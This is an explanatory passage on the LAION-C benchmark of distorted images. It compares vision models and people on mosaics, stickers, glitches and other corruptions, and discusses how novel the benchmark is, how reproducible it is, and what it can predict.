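The mosaic and the stickers test whether a model can recognise the whole picture when its small parts are misleading. The glitches and lines destroy texture. The shapes test whether a model can recognise partly hidden objects, and the checkerboard tests whether it can adjust to lighting that varies across the image.

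Li and colleagues applied the distortions to 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 categories, such as dog, boat and chair, producing 131,040 test images. They removed photographs that showed objects from more than one category. They tuned the strongest levels until either people or a standard transformer did no better than guessing, or about 6% correct.

At those levels, the stickers and shapes hide an estimated 92% to 93% of the object, so the label may no longer apply. To test whether the task was possible, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large transformer, on ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, though it reached only 67% on the stickers. Most of the pictures evidently still contain useful information, but some of it may be in the background, since a model could use water visible between the stickers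 to predict "boat" without recognising the boat itself.

### How unfamiliar are the distortions?

Models score lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that LAION-C is less familiar to the models. This is weak evidence, because a familiar corruption can also lower scores if it is severe enough. A dog that is nine-tenths covered is hard to recognise even for a model trained on many images of half-hidden dogs. The developers also tuned LAION-C's strongest corruption levels to be nearly impossible.

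They also measured how far each test set is from LAION. The Fréchet inception distance compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of two collections' CLIP embeddings:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

The distance to LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how hard the pictures are to classify. But the distance also reflects what the pictures show, and LAION-C contains only 16 object categories. Measuring the distance from LAION to the undistorted photographs would show how much the distortions add.

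Some of the six distortions are less exotic than others. People post photomosaics and glitch art online, and the code for the glitched pictures follows a public program for making such effects. Training data from the web probably includes some of both, though perhaps none as strongly distorted as LAION-C's images. Searching LAION for each of the six distortions would allow a fairer comparison with the search for ImageNet-C's corruptions.

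### Models against people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of 48,000 images. The table gives some of the accuracies they published in 2025, as percentages averaged over the five levels.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
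| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-H | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

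The human scores come from 19 students in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student saw ten blocks of 60 pictures, apparently with one distortion in the first five blocks and another in the rest. If so, no student saw more than two of the six distortions, and the "best person" row combines the top results of at least three people.

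Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. EVA-G, a very large transformer, beats the average of the best human results by 12 points but trails on the mosaic, line and glitch corruptions. On a benchmark of only those three, the best human results would average 64% and EVA-G's 58%. The models' advantage comes from pictures with hidden parts and uneven light.

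EVA was trained to predict the missing pieces of partly covered pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest this may have prepared it for hidden parts. That explanation doesn't fit every result. BEiT-v2, which was also trained to fill in missing pieces, scores 43.8% on the stickers, better than every listed model except EVA-G, but only 11.8% on the geometric shapes, well below ResNet-50.

People and models also tend to fail on different pictures. Cohen's kappa between them, calculated from which pictures each got right, was at most about 0.45. When GPT-4o misclassified a picture with stickers, the cause was typically what the stickers showed.

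In Zimmerli and colleagues' experiment, people did better than every model. Six participants sorted photographs into ten categories through a half-transparent pattern of polygons, with no time limit. At the strongest setting they got 93% right, while the two best of five models got about 87%. Each level used 25 pictures, so that gap is only one or two pictures per person. But CLIP scored 69% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26%, and those gaps are too large to be chance. The longer viewing time and the transparent pattern probably both helped people, and EVA was not among the five models. So whether machines outdo people at unfamiliar pictures seems to depend on the distortion and the time allowed.

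### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published ImageNet-C or LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026. The table uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much newer models have since replaced both it and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The older models' scores don't show that LAION-C is still hard for current models.

Tests on undistorted photographs also use older models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o because problems with OpenAI's API made GPT-5 hard to test reliably. The 25.7% score on ImageNet-C comes from an April 2026 paper that tested CLIP, a model from 2021. The adaptation method proposed in that paper raised the score only to 26.3%.

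Parts of ImageNet-C seem too easy for some current uses. In May 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues reported that only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across several networks, so they used only those two in their further experiments.

### Can artificial distortions predict anything useful?

An obvious objection to LAION-C is that it includes images no car's camera would produce, such as mosaics of tiny photographs. Li and colleagues present the benchmark as a proxy for challenges that nobody has foreseen. If they are right, its scores should predict how well models handle unforeseen challenges in real use, but the published comparisons don't test this.

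Benchmarks can be compared by how well they separate models. Among nine models trained on LAION, scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of 10 on other test sets. But the four LAION-trained models in the full results table have average scores between 36% and 57%, with a standard deviation of only 10 points. The 27-point figure probably includes the differences between mild and strong corruption levels, which the developers deliberately made large. A wide spread also helps a buyer only if the benchmark ranks the models correctly.

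Another comparison uses Kendall's tau, $\tau = (C-D)/(C+D)$, where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. For 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, $\tau$ between ImageNet-C and LAION-C is 0.66, so 83% of the pairs have the same order on both, although Li and colleagues emphasise the disagreement. These models therefore rank similarly on familiar and artificial corruptions, perhaps because generally better models do well on both.

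To test whether LAION-C predicts how models handle surprises, researchers could rank older models by their LAION-C scores and check the ranking against photographs of a camera fault or road hazard that became known only after those models were trained. Until someone does this, an engineer who knows that the cameras will face snow has more reason to trust synthetic snow than LAION-C, because results on synthetic snow have correlated with results on real snow.

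### How long does novelty last?

ViT-H gained 30 points from training on the six distortions, which shows how quickly they stop testing a model on unfamiliar images. The images and code are public, and Li and colleagues can only ask others not to train on them. In some experiments, such as *Back to Source* (2026), the distortions become familiar during the test itself because the models keep adapting to the images they receive.

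That paper also shows that new distortions have the usual reproducibility problems. To save memory, its mosaics use 5,000 small pictures instead of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The random seed was fixed, so the paper's own images are repeatable, but the tiles will match the original image's colours less closely because there are fewer pictures to choose from.

Changing a few settings of a known distortion may not make it a new challenge for models that have trained on it. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on photographs covered by one polygon pattern. Its accuracy on a different pattern at twice the opacity rose from 26% to 87%. The improvement also carried over to polygons with other numbers of sides and to rotated patterns, but much less to new colours. A developer who wants to renew a test therefore has to change something that the models haven't learned to ignore.

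Keeping the distortions secret would preserve their novelty, but other laboratories couldn't repeat the test. A compromise is to publish a checksum of the image files before testing the models and release the files afterward. Readers could then confirm that nobody had altered the files, although the distortions would no longer be new for later models.

### When familiarity is an advantage

A driving system should be familiar with fog, so a test of its performance in fog should give it full credit for finding pedestrians, even if it can do so because its developers trained it on many foggy streets. ImageNet-C's corruptions don't have to be new to the system for this purpose, although training on the test's own fog function would inflate the score.

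Tests of common corruptions also remain useful because models can fail on them despite extensive training. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and changes to brightness or contrast. The edits changed the models' embeddings enough that Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust, and lowered accuracy in tasks that used those embeddings. Further training made the models more robust without making them less useful.

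A system can also benefit from recognising that its view is poor, since a car that detects fog can slow down. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether 18 vision-language models could identify distortions in four-choice questions without seeing the original picture. The best model got 61.9% right, compared with 60.2% for the average person and 65.7% for a majority vote among people, so the task is hard for people too. These scores don't replace a test of how well a model finds pedestrians in fog, because a model may recognise an object through a distortion it can't name.
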